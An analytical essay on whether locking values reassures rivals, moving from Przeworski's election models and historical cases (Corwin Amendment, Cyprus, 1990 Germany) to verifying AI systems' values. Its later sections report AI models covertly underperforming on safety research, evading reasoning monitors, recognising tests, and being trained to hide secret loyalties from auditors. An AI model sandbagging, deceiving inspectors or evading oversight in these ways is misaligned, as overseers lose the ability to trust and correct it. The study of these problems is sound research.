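An example, with numbers that are not Przeworski's, shows how much the loser's decision depends on later elections. Suppose the winner gets 0.7 in each term and the loser 0.3, and both value each term at 80 percent of the one before. An income of 1 per term forever is then worth 5, of which 4 comes from terms after the first. If the loser has an even chance of winning each later election, it expects an average of 0.5 per term from then on, so complying is worth 0.3 + 4 × 0.5, or 2.3. If rebelling would give it an even chance of taking everything for good, at a cost of 0.5, rebelling is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5, or 2, so the loser complies.

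If the loser could never win again, complying would be worth only 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, and it would rebel. With these figures, it complies only if it has at least a 31 percent chance of winning each later election.

The losers in this model can reasonably hope for a change of government even if neither party's values change. A foreign rival, as in Wolford's work on successors, would see a change of party as a change in the state's aims. Locking those aims would therefore make the winning party's programme permanent, and elections would no longer give the losers a reason to comply.

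Przeworski asks why rivals who know their relative strength don't simply agree on a permanent division of the spoils. In the example, the loser would accept a guaranteed share of 0.4, which is worth exactly as much as rebelling. The answer is a problem for the fixed bargains discussed in the previous section. No contract can cover every situation, so somebody has to decide the rest. Whoever has that power can use it to become stronger, and can't credibly promise not to. Rivals therefore write down what they can agree on and take turns deciding everything else.

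The historical record broadly fits this argument. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski 2014) draws on about 3,000 elections since 1788. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never transferred power peacefully between parties through an election. On average, countries took nine elections to reach their first change of government, 3.4 more to reach the second and 2.3 more to reach the third. The first is hard because nobody yet knows whether the winners will let the losers compete again, or even live. When Przeworski told a reformer in the Polish Communist party that the party would lose a competitive election, the reformer replied that what mattered was what they would lose. A party in that position needs some permanent protection for its members' lives and freedom before it can risk losing office.

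Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, counts unbroken runs of elections between 1820 and 2008. Of the runs in which power had never changed hands, 51 percent ended in a constitutional breakdown. The figure was 18 percent after one change of government and 13 percent after two. No run broke down after more than six changes, unless one counts France in 1940, which had experienced nine.

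Countries that have managed several handovers of power may be ones where handovers were always going to be easy. Wealth also matters a lot. In Przeworski's 1999 figures, a democracy with an income per person below $1,000 had an expected life of about eight years, and no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. People in a rich country have more to lose from a civil war, whatever their hopes for the next election. In Przeworski's regressions, past handovers still make breakdown less likely after allowing for income. Democracies are also more likely to fall when one party holds more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, as one would expect if the losers need a realistic chance of winning.

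After the American presidential election of 2020, the loser refused to concede and a crowd invaded Congress. Przeworski's model, which uses a country's income and its history of handovers, gave a constitutional breakdown a chance of roughly one in a billion. The constitution held, but no rich democracy with a long record of peaceful handovers had been through anything similar. Przeworski suspects that polarisation was the factor missing from the model. In a model with Gonzalo Rivero and Tianyang Xi, parties respect results when the difference between winning and losing is neither too small nor too large. If the difference is greater than what they would lose in a violent conflict, the losers resist, even though they might win next time.

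### Coups in a world with AI

Shulman uses similar reasoning to explain how democracies avoid coups. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them, partly because election losers don't expect the winners to treat them horribly. The host, Rob Wiblin, restates this in terms closer to Przeworski's and adds that the losers will have a chance to win back power. Shulman also gives weight to civilian control of the armed forces and to soldiers who would refuse to take part in a coup.

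AI could weaken that last protection by replacing the soldiers. Przeworski's essay points to another risk. Election losers can judge from the votes roughly how a fight would go, because where people are equally strong or equally armed, the side with more voters would probably win. Przeworski notes that votes stop being a good guide once warfare becomes professional and technical. If machines did most of the fighting, a party with 60 percent of the vote might have no way to resist one that controlled the machines.

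In the numerical example, suppose the losers fear that the winners will use AI to end real competition before the next election, leaving them with 0.3 permanently. If they think the chance of this is z, complying is worth 2.3 − 0.8z, which is less than 2, the value of rebelling, when z is above 37.5 percent. The losers would then have a motive for a preventive attack at home, even if the winners had so far obeyed every rule.

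Shulman's proposals are meant to protect the rules from whoever is in office. Military and police AI systems would refuse to join a coup and would also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, since plotters could otherwise retrain a system that refused. Several factions would audit the systems together, and changing the systems' principles would need broad support, such as a supermajority. Shulman also suggests holding elections more often if technology is advancing ten or a hundred times faster than before, because much more could happen within one term. These proposals would fix some of the AI systems' values so that the government's aims could still change.

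Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, told 80,000 Hours in another interview that military coups have mostly happened outside the most mature democracies. He added that this pattern may not continue because AI will bring new vulnerabilities. He gave Venezuela as an example of a slower danger. It was a fairly healthy democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez came to power and removed nearly all the checks and balances over the next ten or twenty years.

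### The Corwin Amendment of 1861

Attempts to make a political bargain permanent are harder to learn from than elections. There are fewer of them, and leaders tend to make them when a crisis is already severe, so many would fail whatever their design. Successful attempts also attract less attention. For example, historians of war have little reason to write about the US Constitution's guarantee that no state will lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The American, Cypriot and German cases below can show how permanence might reassure or provoke, but not how often it does either.

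Lincoln's *First Inaugural Address and Message to the Special Session* addressed a country that was already breaking up. Seven slave states had announced their secession between his election in November 1860 and his inauguration on 4 March 1861. He was the first president openly opposed to slavery, but he and other Republicans insisted they had neither the power nor the intention to interfere with it in the states where it existed.

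Slaveholders were worried about the long term as well as Lincoln's immediate plans. In its declaration of secession, South Carolina complained that hostility to slavery was growing in the North, and that Lincoln had said the public should come to believe slavery was on its way to extinction. A promise of restraint from Lincoln's government would not protect slaveholders from a later government.

Congress tried to offer slavery lasting protection. Contextus' *Corwin Amendment (1861)* recounts that the outgoing president, James Buchanan, encouraged Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio to find a way to reassure Southerners. The resulting amendment prohibited any future amendment that would let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery within a state. The Senate passed it 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds required, hours before Lincoln took office. Magness, in *Abraham Lincoln and the Corwin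 Amendment*, calls it the only product of a winter of desperate attempts at compromise.

Buchanan signed the Corwin Amendment, though presidents have no role in amending the Constitution. According to Ohio Civil War Central's *Corwin Amendment*, Lincoln told the country he had "no objection" to making its protection of slavery "express and irrevocable", and he sent it to the states. The seven states that had seceded refused to consider it, and war broke out in April. Ohio ratified the amendment in May and Maryland the following January, but it never came close to the three-quarters of the states it needed.

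The simplest explanation for the failure is timing. The people Congress most wanted to reassure had already left the Union and were setting up their own government, whose constitution prohibited any law against property in slaves. Eight other slave states had not seceded when the amendment passed. Four of them joined the Confederacy after the fighting began and Lincoln called for troops, and four stayed. The amendment may have helped Unionists in those states for a few weeks, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened that spring.

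The amendment also protected slavery against a remote danger. There were 34 states in 1861, and 15 of them allowed slavery. Abolishing it by constitutional amendment required three-quarters of the states, so if all 15 refused, the others could not have done it until the country had 60 states. Slaveholders had more pressing fears. They wanted to take slavery into the western territories, and the Republican Party existed largely to stop them. They also feared that Republican officials would build up an antislavery party within the South, and that states on the northern edge of the slave region would give up slavery on their own. The amendment addressed none of these fears. Lincoln could accept it because slavery, unable to spread, could still eventually die out with the consent of the slave states, as he hoped.

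Even on the point it did cover, the amendment depended on people whom slaveholders distrusted. Anyone could read it, but enforcement would fall to a Congress, courts and an army that the free states would increasingly control. Several Northern states were already obstructing the return of people who had escaped from slavery, which the Constitution required. A later generation might also have repealed the amendment and then abolished slavery. The political scientist Barry Weingast has argued that slavery's real protection had been an equal number of free and slave states in the Senate, which gave the South a veto. That balance ended when California joined as a free state in 1850. If he is right, Congress was offering a written promise to replace a protection based on power that the South had already lost.

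The nearly four million enslaved people had no part in the bargain, so the amendment should not be judged only by whether it could have prevented the war. A successful lock would have calmed the slaveholders by taking away the enslaved people's best hope of a national law to free them. Civil War News' *Abraham Lincoln, Emancipation and the Corwin Amendment* calls the Republicans' part in it "morally troubling in many ways", and notes that the amendment would have become the Thirteenth. The Thirteenth Amendment that the states ratified in December 1865 instead abolished slavery. It came after a war that killed more than 600,000 people, and it is still not obvious that a peace with slavery locked in would have been better.

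### Cyprus, 1960–63

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that few of its people had wanted. Most Greek Cypriots, nearly four-fifths of the population, had hoped for union with Greece, and some had fought a guerrilla war against the British for it. Turkish Cypriots, a little under a fifth, expected to be powerless in a Greek state, and many preferred partition. Greece and Turkey negotiated a compromise in Zurich in 1959 that ruled out both union and partition.

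Under the constitution, the president would always be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots would have 30 percent of the seats in parliament and of the civil service, and 40 percent of the army. Tax laws needed a separate majority among each community's representatives. The constitution listed the central provisions of the compromise as Basic Articles, and Article 182 barred any amendment to them.

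Each community could see whether the other was following these rules. A constitutional court headed by a neutral foreign judge would settle disputes. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the Basic Articles by treaty, and each reserved the right to act alone to restore them if the three couldn't agree on a response. Greece and Turkey also stationed small forces on the island. On paper, this was much stronger protection than the Corwin Amendment offered, because foreign armies could enforce it.

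Cyprus's power-sharing arrangement lasted about three years. Turkish Cypriot representatives blocked tax legislation because they thought the government was not honouring their share of public jobs and their right to separate town councils. The two sides could not agree on how to organise the army. In 1963 the constitutional court ruled against both communities over the town councils, and its president resigned soon afterwards. On 30 November President Makarios proposed thirteen changes to the constitution. They would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the town councils, and cut the Turkish Cypriot share of public posts to match their share of the population. Turkey rejected the changes in mid-December, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December. Several hundred people died over the following months, most of them Turkish Cypriots, and some 25,000 Turkish Cypriots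 left their homes. UN peacekeepers arrived in March 1964.

One reading is that permanence provoked the conflict. Greek Cypriots objected to the arrangement, but the constitution gave them no lawful way to change its main parts, so they had less reason to be patient than a party that has just lost an election. The opposite reading is that the Basic Articles made the state tolerable to Turkish Cypriots, and the attempt to remove them caused the conflict. Both may be true. Unchangeable terms can reassure a minority by denying the majority any hope of change, but the majority's resentment can then endanger the minority.

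But much of the violence has other explanations. Both communities had armed organisations before independence and kept them afterwards. Many leaders on each side saw the republic as a stage towards union or partition. The Akritas plan, a secret Greek Cypriot document that a newspaper published in 1966, described amending the constitution as a step towards ending the guarantees and opening the way to union. If people already held such aims, an easily amended constitution might have alarmed Turkish Cypriots even sooner.

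The quarrel over town councils is also hard to explain by permanence alone. The constitution required the president and vice-president to review that arrangement within four years, so Greek Cypriots had a legal way to seek change, yet the dispute did as much as any other to break the government. Distrust seems a better explanation for that part of the crisis, because each side thought a concession would lead to further demands.

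Turkey could threaten to invade over a breach of the constitution, but this was weak enforcement because an invasion was too drastic a response to an ordinary dispute, such as one over a tax bill. In 1964, with no Turkish Cypriot members present, parliament merged the two highest courts, and the new court upheld the change on the ground that the state had to function. The Basic Articles stayed in the constitution, but the government worked without them. Turkey invaded in July 1974, citing the treaty, after officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew Makarios. It took more than a third of the island but did not restore the 1960 constitution.

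### The German settlement of 1990

When the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, many of Germany's neighbours feared what a united Germany might become. Poland was the most exposed. About a quarter of Germany's prewar territory had gone to Poland and the Soviet Union after 1945. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was slow to say that a united Germany would give it up for good, because he had to think of voters whose families came from there. The Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and did not want their withdrawal to leave behind a stronger enemy.

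The two German states signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France in Moscow on 12 September 1990. It made the existing borders final, and Germany promised never to claim any other territory. Germany also renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and agreed to reduce its armed forces to 370,000 within four years, from a combined total of well over half a million. No foreign troops or nuclear weapons would enter the former East Germany after the Soviet army left. The treaty has no expiry date and no withdrawal clause. Germany confirmed its border with Poland in a separate treaty that November.

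Much of this was easy to check without knowing what German leaders ultimately wanted. A state can't move a border in secret, and if its army is a third larger than it has declared, it can't hide that for long. International inspectors were already monitoring West Germany's nuclear industry, and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed the same November, let the countries of both alliances inspect one another's equipment.

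The treaty also left Germans free to change their aims. They could elect a nationalist government in 2030, and it would still be bound by the commitments of 1990. Germany did little to reduce p, the chance that its aims would turn hostile, but tried to reduce the harm if they did. This was close to Fearon's suggestion that a rising state give up some of its new strength in advance. Germany also gave the Soviet Union about 12 billion marks towards moving and housing its soldiers. The last of them left in August 1994, four months early.

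The comparison between Germany and Cyprus is weak evidence that narrow commitments work better than broad ones, because the circumstances were so different. The Soviet Union was short of money, close to collapse and unwilling to fight a war in Germany whatever the treaty's terms. West Germany had been a stable democracy for forty years and belonged to NATO and the European Community, so its neighbours knew much more about its intentions than Greek and Turkish Cypriots knew about each other's in 1960. American troops would also remain in the country. Most Germans had stopped wanting the lost territories back, so under the treaty they renounced something they no longer intended to fight for. The Basic Articles, by contrast, obliged Greek Cypriots to share power every day with people they outnumbered four to one.

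The troop limit has hardly had to restrain anyone either. German governments cut the army to fewer than 200,000 because they saw no threat and wanted to save money. They began to enlarge it again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, aiming for about 260,000 active soldiers in the 2030s, still far below the limit.

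## Can an AI's values be fixed and checked well enough to reassure a rival?

Germany's neighbours could count its soldiers and see where its borders ran. An AI system's values are much harder to observe, and even its developers have to infer them from what it writes and does. A rival that wanted to rely on a value lock would need good evidence for four claims:

- The system's present values are ones the rival can tolerate.
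- Nobody can alter those values, including the system's owners, and they will not drift as the system learns.
- The systems that replace it will have the same values.
- Its owners have no other powerful system that they have not disclosed.

If any of these is false, the other three offer little protection. For example, a government could show inspectors a peaceful system that nobody can retrain and build an aggressive one somewhere else.

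### Why such a guarantee is hard to give

Patell and Guest discuss this as *foreclosure guarantees*, steps a state takes now that would make it very hard or impossible to threaten a rival's survival later. One kind would limit what AI systems can do, for example by making them unable to design an overwhelming new weapon. Another kind, closer to a value lock, would limit what they are willing to do, so that a system might be able to design the weapon but would refuse even if its own government asked.

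Developers can't yet build an AI system that refuses reliably, and users often get systems to do things that the developers tried to rule out. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior, can also cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse. State A would presumably hold the weights of its own systems, so State B would need to know both that the model refused when it was inspected and that nobody had retrained it since.

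B's inspectors would have trouble establishing that the systems they knew about behaved well, or that A had no others. To rule out a secret system, they might have to track large amounts of computing hardware throughout A's territory. A would also want to keep its methods secret from B, which could use them to build a more capable system of its own.

Even a system that kept to its values could give A the means to dominate B. For example, it might refuse to design weapons but help with materials science, and A's own engineers could then turn the new materials into a missile defence. Patell and Guest point out that a full guarantee would have to cover such dual-use inventions, and might therefore stop AI systems from helping with a lot of beneficial research. If B's quarrel is with A's government, fixing the values of A's AI systems solves only part of the problem.

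AI systems also help to build their successors. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. If the guarantee included this condition, it would extend to every later system. But they expect this to be even harder than steering a single system, and there may be many successors. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed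 its early-warning threshold.

A successor model does not always behave like its predecessor, even when the same company trains both within a few months. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra, because it was more deceptive than the original. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the company's head of safety systems said that the update was less lazy but did not stay well enough within the limits of what users had authorised. OpenAI noticed this change before release, but B would need confidence that A would notice every such change and want to reverse it.

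### What inspectors could check

Because an AI system is software, A could offer B a copy of its decision-maker, which would be impossible with a human leader. B could question the copy, put it through simulated crises and study its internal workings. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that developers could design systems for this kind of scrutiny, perhaps so that supervisors could read the systems' thoughts directly.

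But B would have to know that the copy was genuine. A could hand over a doctored version, or a true copy of one system while different ones ran elsewhere or stayed offline until activated. B could ask to read the software directly from the machines running it, but would then need proof that these were the machines running A's important systems. Even a genuine copy might work out that it was in a simulation and behave well until the test ended. A would also be taking a large risk by giving B its most powerful system. Very capable AI systems might solve these problems in ways nobody has thought of, but they might also find new ways to deceive one another.

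Research on AI treaties offers a partial answer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how a state could prove that its large-scale AI work follows agreed rules. It would have to show that its models and their outputs were produced as it claims, and that the models pass the agreed tests. It would also have to account for all the computing in its known data centres and show that it has no hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would target the weakest of these checks, so the scheme is only as reliable as that check.

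The same methods could expose a fake copy. A declares which model it is using, and devices in its data centres record some of what the chips do. Inspectors choose a sample of the recorded outputs and try to reproduce them by running the declared model on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, A is probably using the model it declared. Inspectors can then use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. If it does, A had little capacity left for a secret system in those buildings.

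Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which models and code the chips run | Untrusted suppliers and other severe security problems |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
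| Power meters and similar sensors | Computing that A has not accounted for | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

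The layers that rely on hardware check computing use. Those that rely on people might also reveal intentions, since an engineer could report that A had given its system a secret loyalty. All six layers identify the model so that somebody can test it, but none measures its values. Baker and colleagues treat the design of good tests as a separate, unsolved problem. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, similarly defines verification in terms of how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they have tested it properly.

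Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about checking computing use. They judge that rules on data-centre computing, which nobody can verify today, could be verifiable after five years of serious effort, even assuming that states will be able to train large models across many small data centres and will use AI for their most secret work. Their plan includes a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run tests without exposing what it is testing. B could examine A's model there without being able to copy it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, also argues that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to give up their secrets. But he and his colleagues expect detailed checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain very difficult, and B may fear weapons most.

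Hardware could also enforce an agreed limit. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are proposed devices on AI chips that would block any work that broke the limit. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several more years to develop. With a FlexHEG, A could prove that its chips run only one approved model. Proving that they run only models with values harmless to B would first require a way for inspectors to identify such models.

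Retraining creates another gap. Baker and colleagues concentrate on computing work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Building a leading model takes that much, but changing a finished model's behaviour can take very little. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave existing models hidden tendencies, including secret geopolitical loyalties, by training them on 6,000 conversations or 40,000 invented documents. Inspectors looking for months of heavy computing would miss a job that small. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might eventually close this gap by encrypting a model so that only monitored chips could run it.

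It is already much easier to show that a model has not changed than to find out what it values. Inspectors can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the weights and compare it with an earlier one, since altering even one weight would almost certainly change the fingerprint. A system with fixed weights can still behave differently as it accumulates notes and instructions, so freezing the weights does not quite lock its values. Still, A may be able to prove that it has frozen a system years before it can prove what the system values. Proof of the freeze alone could be worse than no proof for a rival that had been hoping A's aims would improve. B was such a rival in the earlier example, and a lock on unknown values led it to attack whether A was harmful or not.

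### How well auditors can read a model today

Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 models to measure how well auditing works. They gave each model one of 14 hidden tendencies and trained it not to admit to it. In each run, an AI investigator running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 examined one model and made ten guesses about its tendency. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation and 58 percent using its best tool. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many different fragments of text, and the model under examination continued them outside its usual role as an assistant.

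Tools that look inside a model helped less than conversation did, even though they ought to come closer to the model's values. For models that had learned their tendency from documents and had received the milder of two kinds of training not to confess it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity toward honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22 percent.

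The best tool found the tendency more than 80 percent of the time in models trained on documents. It helped much less with models trained on conversations, and hardly at all once those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A government that wanted to hide its system's loyalties would choose that combination.

B's inspectors might do better or worse than this, because the targets and the investigator were both well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and it isn't clear whether progress will help more with hiding things or with finding them. But the investigator knew that every model contained something hidden. B would not know that about A's system, so it would have to decide how to interpret an audit that found nothing.

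Developers can miss problems even in their own models. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research without telling anyone. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes a project that made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model. OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

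OpenAI's monitors did not flag Astra's underperformance on safety research as misalignment. According to company passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less in most of the sessions that first worried researchers. The performance gap nearly disappeared only when OpenAI excluded every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious about work that looks dangerous. The company found no evidence of a plan to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

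A rival's inspectors would have the same difficulty. They could measure exactly what a system did and still not know whether it acted from a scruple or a hostile aim. The case also matters for successor models, because making sure that the next model keeps a guarantee is safety research, the kind of work Astra did badly.

Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests that told them to try. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the written reasoning. Behavioural tests are also becoming less useful, because models increasingly recognise them. According to the newsletter Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research decided that its tests of Astra were of limited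 use for this reason. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's next public version showed still more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undiscovered misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, which is close to what B would want to know. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how the company trained its current models, and direct assessments of them. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

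In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

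This would not reassure B much. If A's system is safe mainly because it is weak, B will have less reason to feel reassured as the system improves, and B is worried about what happens when A is strong. METR also worked from an internal document that Anthropic chose to share, under terms that let the company veto publication, although it did not do so. Anthropic mainly asks whether its training has gone wrong by accident, but B would also have to ask whether A had trained the system to deceive inspectors.

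### Whether trained values last

Astra's reluctance developed during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The gap between the two kinds of task was close to zero early in that stage and grew to six points as it went on. OpenAI found that one of its automated graders had, in certain tests, scored quiet underperformance higher than either an open refusal or a complete job, but could not establish that this caused the gap. The gap vanished when researchers took the finished model and subtracted the changes that one particular set of training data had made to its weights. This did not settle the cause either, because subtracting weight changes is not a normal way to train a model.

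Training therefore produced a trait that nobody intended, and a fairly simple edit removed its most measurable effect. A lock would have to stop further training from introducing new motives by accident, and stop anyone with the weights from deliberately removing the old ones.

The documents in which companies publish their models' intended values neither fix those values nor let a rival check them. Anthropic replaced the constitution it uses to train its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which serves a similar purpose, in October 2026. A rival that had based its plans on the earlier texts, including anything they said about respecting other countries, would have had to study the new ones and guess how long they would last. Models also do not always do what their developers have written. OpenAI wants a model that objects to a task to say so, but Astra often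 kept quiet about its objections.

Policies that companies write to restrain themselves can change too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi observes that Anthropic can rewrite its main safety policy at any time, so the policy ultimately depends on trust. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, reports a complaint from one critic, Nathan Calvin, that the latest version drops the company's earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic may have had good reasons for every revision, but a rival must consider that later management could revise the policy for bad reasons.

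### How leftover doubt affects the rival's decision

Imperfect checks can still prevent a war, because they only need to reduce B's doubts below the level at which it would attack. The earlier game can show how good the checks must be. The extension that follows is not in Patell and Guest.

Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A's system is harmful, and that a perfect lock rules out any change. An audit catches a harmful system with probability d and never accuses a harmless one. If g is B's initial doubt, then after a clean result its doubt is

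g(1 − d) / [g(1 − d) + (1 − g)].

The table uses the two AuditBench success rates only as illustrations, alongside an audit that finds nothing and a much better audit.

| Chance that the audit catches a harmful system | B's doubt after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 35.5% | 22% |
| 58% | 15% |
| 88% | 5% |

If a war would harm B one-fifth as much as exploitation, B attacks when it puts the risk of exploitation above 20 percent. A clean result from the audit that catches 35.5 percent of harmful systems would leave the risk slightly above that threshold, so B would still attack. A clean result from the audit that catches 58 percent would prevent the attack. If B feared for its existence and would attack over a 5 percent risk, the audit would have to catch about 88 percent of harmful systems. If harmful systems always recognised the test and behaved well, B would learn nothing from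 a clean result, however many times it repeated the audit. If the AI failed the audit, B would have a reason to attack.

B must also allow for the chance that the values drift. Suppose each new system has a 98 percent chance of inheriting harmless values from the one before, and A will build ten generations before B's position is secure. The chance that harmless values survive all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7 percent. A clean result from the 58 percent audit leaves an 85 percent chance that A's system is harmless now, so the chance that both it and its last successor are harmless is 0.85 × 0.817, or about 69 percent. B's risk of exploitation is then 31 percent, slightly more than with a perfect lock and no audit. To keep the risk below 20 percent, each generation would need about a 99.4 percent chance of passing on harmless values.

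A possible hidden system has a similar effect. If B has the same clean audit and a perfect lock, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A has a secret and hostile system, its total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or just over 19 percent, which leaves almost no room for doubt about drift.

These sums treat the doubts as independent, but the doubts probably overlap, since a government willing to plant a secret loyalty in one system is also more likely to hide another system. If so, the total risk is somewhat lower than the sums, though a single discovered lie would also damage B's confidence in everything else A had shown it.

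### Locking in a mistake

Successfully locking an AI's values would create a different danger. Researchers often regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as essential for preventing accidents, and Patell and Guest warn that a guarantee lasting through many generations would probably mean deliberately suppressing that ability. OpenAI first noticed Astra's behaviour on 20 August 2026, after training the model, and is now adjusting how it trains later ones. If it had locked the values of Astra and all its successors in July, it would have discovered the problem too late to correct it.

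B also has reason to care about this. A flaw that makes A's system dangerous to A's own citizens may make it dangerous to B, and if A didn't intend the flaw, A will want to repair it. In the earlier model, A's ability to make repairs raises q, the chance that harmful values improve. But the access that allows repairs also allows someone to retrain a harmless system for conquest, which raises p.

After a clean result from the 58 percent audit, B thinks A's system is about 0.18 times as likely to be harmful as harmless. Under the earlier rule, a lock then makes B safer only if p, the chance that somebody would corrupt a harmless system, is greater than 0.18 times q, the chance that A's engineers would find and correct a harmful flaw in time. If q is 50 percent, p must be above 9 percent. Below that, B is safer if A can still change its system.

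The answer depends on whom B distrusts. If B mainly worries that A's engineers have made a mistake, it should want them to keep working on the system. If B thinks A's leaders deliberately planted hostile values, it can't expect them to repair the system, so q is close to zero and B has little to lose from a lock. B may not know which to worry about, because an audit can detect a dangerous tendency without showing how it got there.

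A could allow changes only when B's inspectors were present and agreed. This would make secret retraining difficult, but B could block a repair because it also made the system more capable, and an urgent fault might not wait for negotiations. Alternatively, A could give up the power to alter the system but keep the power to switch it off. B would have little reason to object. But A would lose its most powerful system whenever it found a serious flaw, and would have to persuade B again that the replacement was safe.

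## Can a commitment reassure without fixing everything?

In 1990 Germany gave up its claims to lost territory and limited its army, but it didn't restrict what its voters could want in the future. A state with powerful AI could likewise commit to specific limits without fixing all its values. Whether this would reassure a rival more than fixing them all depends on how much of the rival's fear the limits remove and how much room they leave for the state's objectionable aims to improve.

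### Rules of conduct

State A could fix how it will treat state B and leave its values otherwise free to change. Its government might become more nationalist or more pacifist, and its AI systems might take on new goals, so long as neither exploited B.

The earlier model can show what such a rule would be worth, although this application of it is not in Patell and Guest. Suppose that if A is harmless when it adopts the rule, the rule is genuine and nobody can remove it. If A is already harmful, assume the worst, which is that it has left itself a way round the rule. A harmless A can no longer turn dangerous, so p is 0. A harmful A is still dangerous, but its aims can improve as before, so q is unchanged. The chance of exploitation is then

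g(1 − q).

If g is 0.3 and q is 0.6, this equals 0.12. The table compares it with the alternatives, with p kept at 0.2 where nothing prevents drift.

| A's commitment | Danger when g = 0.3 | Danger when B is certain A is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Full lock on values | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Rule of conduct that a harmful A can evade | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Rule of conduct that restrains a harmful A half the time | 0.06 | 0.20 |

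If a war would harm B one-fifth as much as exploitation, and B puts g at 0.3, B attacks if A makes no commitment or locks all its values. It waits only if A adopts a rule of conduct. Such a rule can't make B less safe, because it prevents only changes for the worse. But if B would attack over a 5 percent risk of exploitation, the 12 percent risk that remains under the rule is still too high. To lower it to 5 percent, the rule would also have to restrain a harmful A about 58 percent of the time.

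Patell and Guest propose writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China. Developers could train American systems to keep the same promise.

In the modest version of the proposal, people in the United States could get round the clause fairly easily. Its main purpose would be to send a signal, but a weak one, since an aggressive government could add the clause as easily as a restrained government could. Procedures around the clause might matter more. The government could require a public process for changing the specification, audit any system from which someone had removed the clause, and let very few people use such systems. A later government that wanted to exploit B would have to break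 or repeal these rules first, perhaps in front of officials who objected. Patell and Guest expect this to hinder it only slightly. The ambitious version, in which every American system would always refuse to violate sovereignty, would be a foreclosure guarantee, with all the difficulties of one.

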